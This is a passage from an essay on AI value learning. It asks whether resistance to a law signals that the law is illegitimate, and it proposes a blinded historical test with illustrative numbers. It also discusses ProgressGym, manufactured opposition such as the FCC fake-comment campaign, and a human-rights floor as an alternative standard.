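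Next, several judges would classify each law as legitimate or illegitimate by a written moral standard, without seeing how people reacted to the law. They would disagree about some laws, and the tester should publish those disagreements and report the doubtful cases separately instead of forcing a verdict. A second team would measure resistance without knowing the verdicts, using only sources that existed within, say, five years of each law's passage. For the Fugitive Slave Act, this would rule out Wingert's count of hearings, which depended on newspapers digitised a century and a half later. The team would also need to set its reference population, totals and thresholds before starting.

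Here is a possible result, with invented numbers.

| | Rule discounts the law | Rule leaves it at full weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate laws | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Legitimate laws | 18 | 162 | 180 |

The rule classifies 172 of the 200 laws correctly, or 86%, but a rule that never discounted any law would classify 180 correctly, or 90%. The tester should therefore report the two errors separately. The rule discounts 18 of the 180 legitimate laws, a false positive rate of 10%, and misses 10 of the 20 illegitimate ones, a false negative rate of 50%. The likelihood ratio is 5, so resistance is evidence of illegitimacy here, but 18 of the 28 laws that the rule discounts are legitimate.

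Even these figures would not show which kinds of law the errors involved. If 15 of the 18 false positives were laws against discrimination, the rule would be nearly useless for the laws that first made it interesting. The tester should say in advance which kinds of law to examine separately, since searching for patterns afterwards would bring back overfitting.

### Learning values from old texts

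Some AI researchers have begun to test value learning on historical material. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests that uses texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and language models further trained on writing from particular centuries. One test measures whether a method can follow values as they change, and another whether it can predict how they will change next. The researchers want to prevent AI systems from entrenching today's moral mistakes.

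This approach could help meet the hardest condition of a fair test, which is to use only what people knew at the time. A modern language model has been trained on thousands of pages saying that slavery was evil. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares a model's training data to the precedents that guide a judge. By that analogy, a modern model asked to judge the Fugitive Slave Act already has the later precedents, while a model trained only on texts from before 1851 would not have them. A tester could give the older-text model the statute and the newspapers of the day, then compare what it inferred about American values with and without the resistance-based rule. The models in *ProgressGym* are unsuitable for this test because they started as modern models and may retain some of what they learned.

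Old texts have their own bias. Several Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, so the surviving record contains far more from slaveholders than from the people they enslaved. The prediction test also treats later values as correct. In 1870, a model asked to predict white Americans' views in 1900 would have scored well by forecasting that they would abandon Black voters. Predicting changes of opinion is useful, but the test can reward a model for predicting a morally disastrous one.

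### Manufactured resistance

All the historical evidence comes from people who didn't know that an AI system might one day count their protests. If a system used the rule and people knew it, they would have a new reason to protest. A trade group that lost a vote in Congress could try to lower the weight the system gives the law by making opposition look larger than it was.

Kolt and colleagues raise a similar worry about tests of whether AI systems obey the law. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim at it. In the earlier example, illegitimate laws met heavy resistance with probability 0.6 and legitimate ones with probability 0.1. Suppose organised groups now manufacture heavy resistance to 30% of the laws that would otherwise have escaped it, whether legitimate or not. The probabilities become 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 and 0.1 + 0.9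 × 0.3 = 0.37, so the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.9. Heavy resistance would then raise a prior probability of illegitimacy of 0.2 to about 0.33, instead of 0.6. A system that kept using the old ratio would discount many legitimate laws.

People manufactured opposition to the Civil Rights Act without any such incentive. In 1963 and 1964 a lobby called the Coordinating Committee for Fundamental American Freedoms bought newspaper advertisements against the bill across the country. Most of its money came from one rich New Yorker, Wickliffe Draper, and passed through the Mississippi State Sovereignty Commission, a state agency that defended segregation. Readers had no way to tell that the advertisements expressed the views of a state government and a single donor.

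Faking a crowd has since become much easier. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them, mostly in favour of repeal. A 19-year-old student used invented names to submit more than 7 million opposing it.

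Some measures are harder to fake than others. A random-sample poll is fairly safe, because a lobby can't choose whom the pollster calls, but it limits the designer to the majority opposition version. Counting only people who went to jail would exclude invented commenters, but also everyone too frightened to risk arrest. Official defiance may be the easiest to produce, since a friendly state legislature can pass a resolution quickly. A government that wanted its law to keep full weight could also hide opposition by banning protests and arresting the organisers, as segregationist officials did for other reasons.

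AI systems could add to the problem. Kolt and colleagues describe a possible loop in which AI systems help write the laws that then govern them. If such systems also write petitions, comments and news stories about those laws, a system that counts resistance may end up counting the output of other machines.

### A human-rights floor

Using international human rights as a standard, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, avoids most of this, because fake petitions don't change a treaty's text. Caputo points out that alignment researchers have already drawn on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One example is the set of principles the company Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023.

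A designer could turn the suggestion into a discounting rule by giving little weight to any law that violates a listed right. The rule works well on the historical cases. It discounts the Fugitive Slave Act because the Act violates both the Declaration's ban on slavery (Article 4) and its right to a fair hearing (Article 10). The civil rights laws pass easily because they protect listed rights, including equal protection against discrimination (Article 7) and equal suffrage (Article 21). The rule also discounts Montgomery's bus law even if passengers obeyed it quietly, whereas a rule based on counting resistance could not have discounted that law before the boycott.

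This success is a weak test, however, because the Declaration is itself a later verdict on the 1850 Act. The governments that adopted it also represented only part of the world. Forty-eight countries voted for it in 1948 and none against, but only four African countries belonged to the United Nations, and one of them, South Africa, abstained. Most Africans lived under colonial rule and had no vote on the text. The Declaration deserves weight mainly because good arguments support what it says, and those arguments would be just as good if fewer governments had voted for it.

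The listed rights also need interpretation, and interpreters disagree about how they apply to current disputes. The international convention against racial discrimination, which the United States ratified in 1994, covers distinctions with the "purpose or effect" of impairing equal rights. That wording seems to favour critics of the recent changes to disparate-impact enforcement. But the United States ratified the convention on the condition that its courts could not apply it directly, and American officials could argue that the wording covers less than it appears to. A system that used the convention would have to take a side in a dispute that divides American courts and parties. This may be acceptable, but the designer couldn't then call the floor neutral.

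A floor also provides no guidance on laws that stay above it. The sugar import limit that growers lobbied for violates no one's human rights, yet it is poor evidence of what the public values. Most of the laws a system would read are closer to the sugar limit than to the Fugitive Slave Act, so the designer still needs some way to adjust their weights. The record of who lobbied for a law would probably be more useful for this than a count of the people who protested against it.
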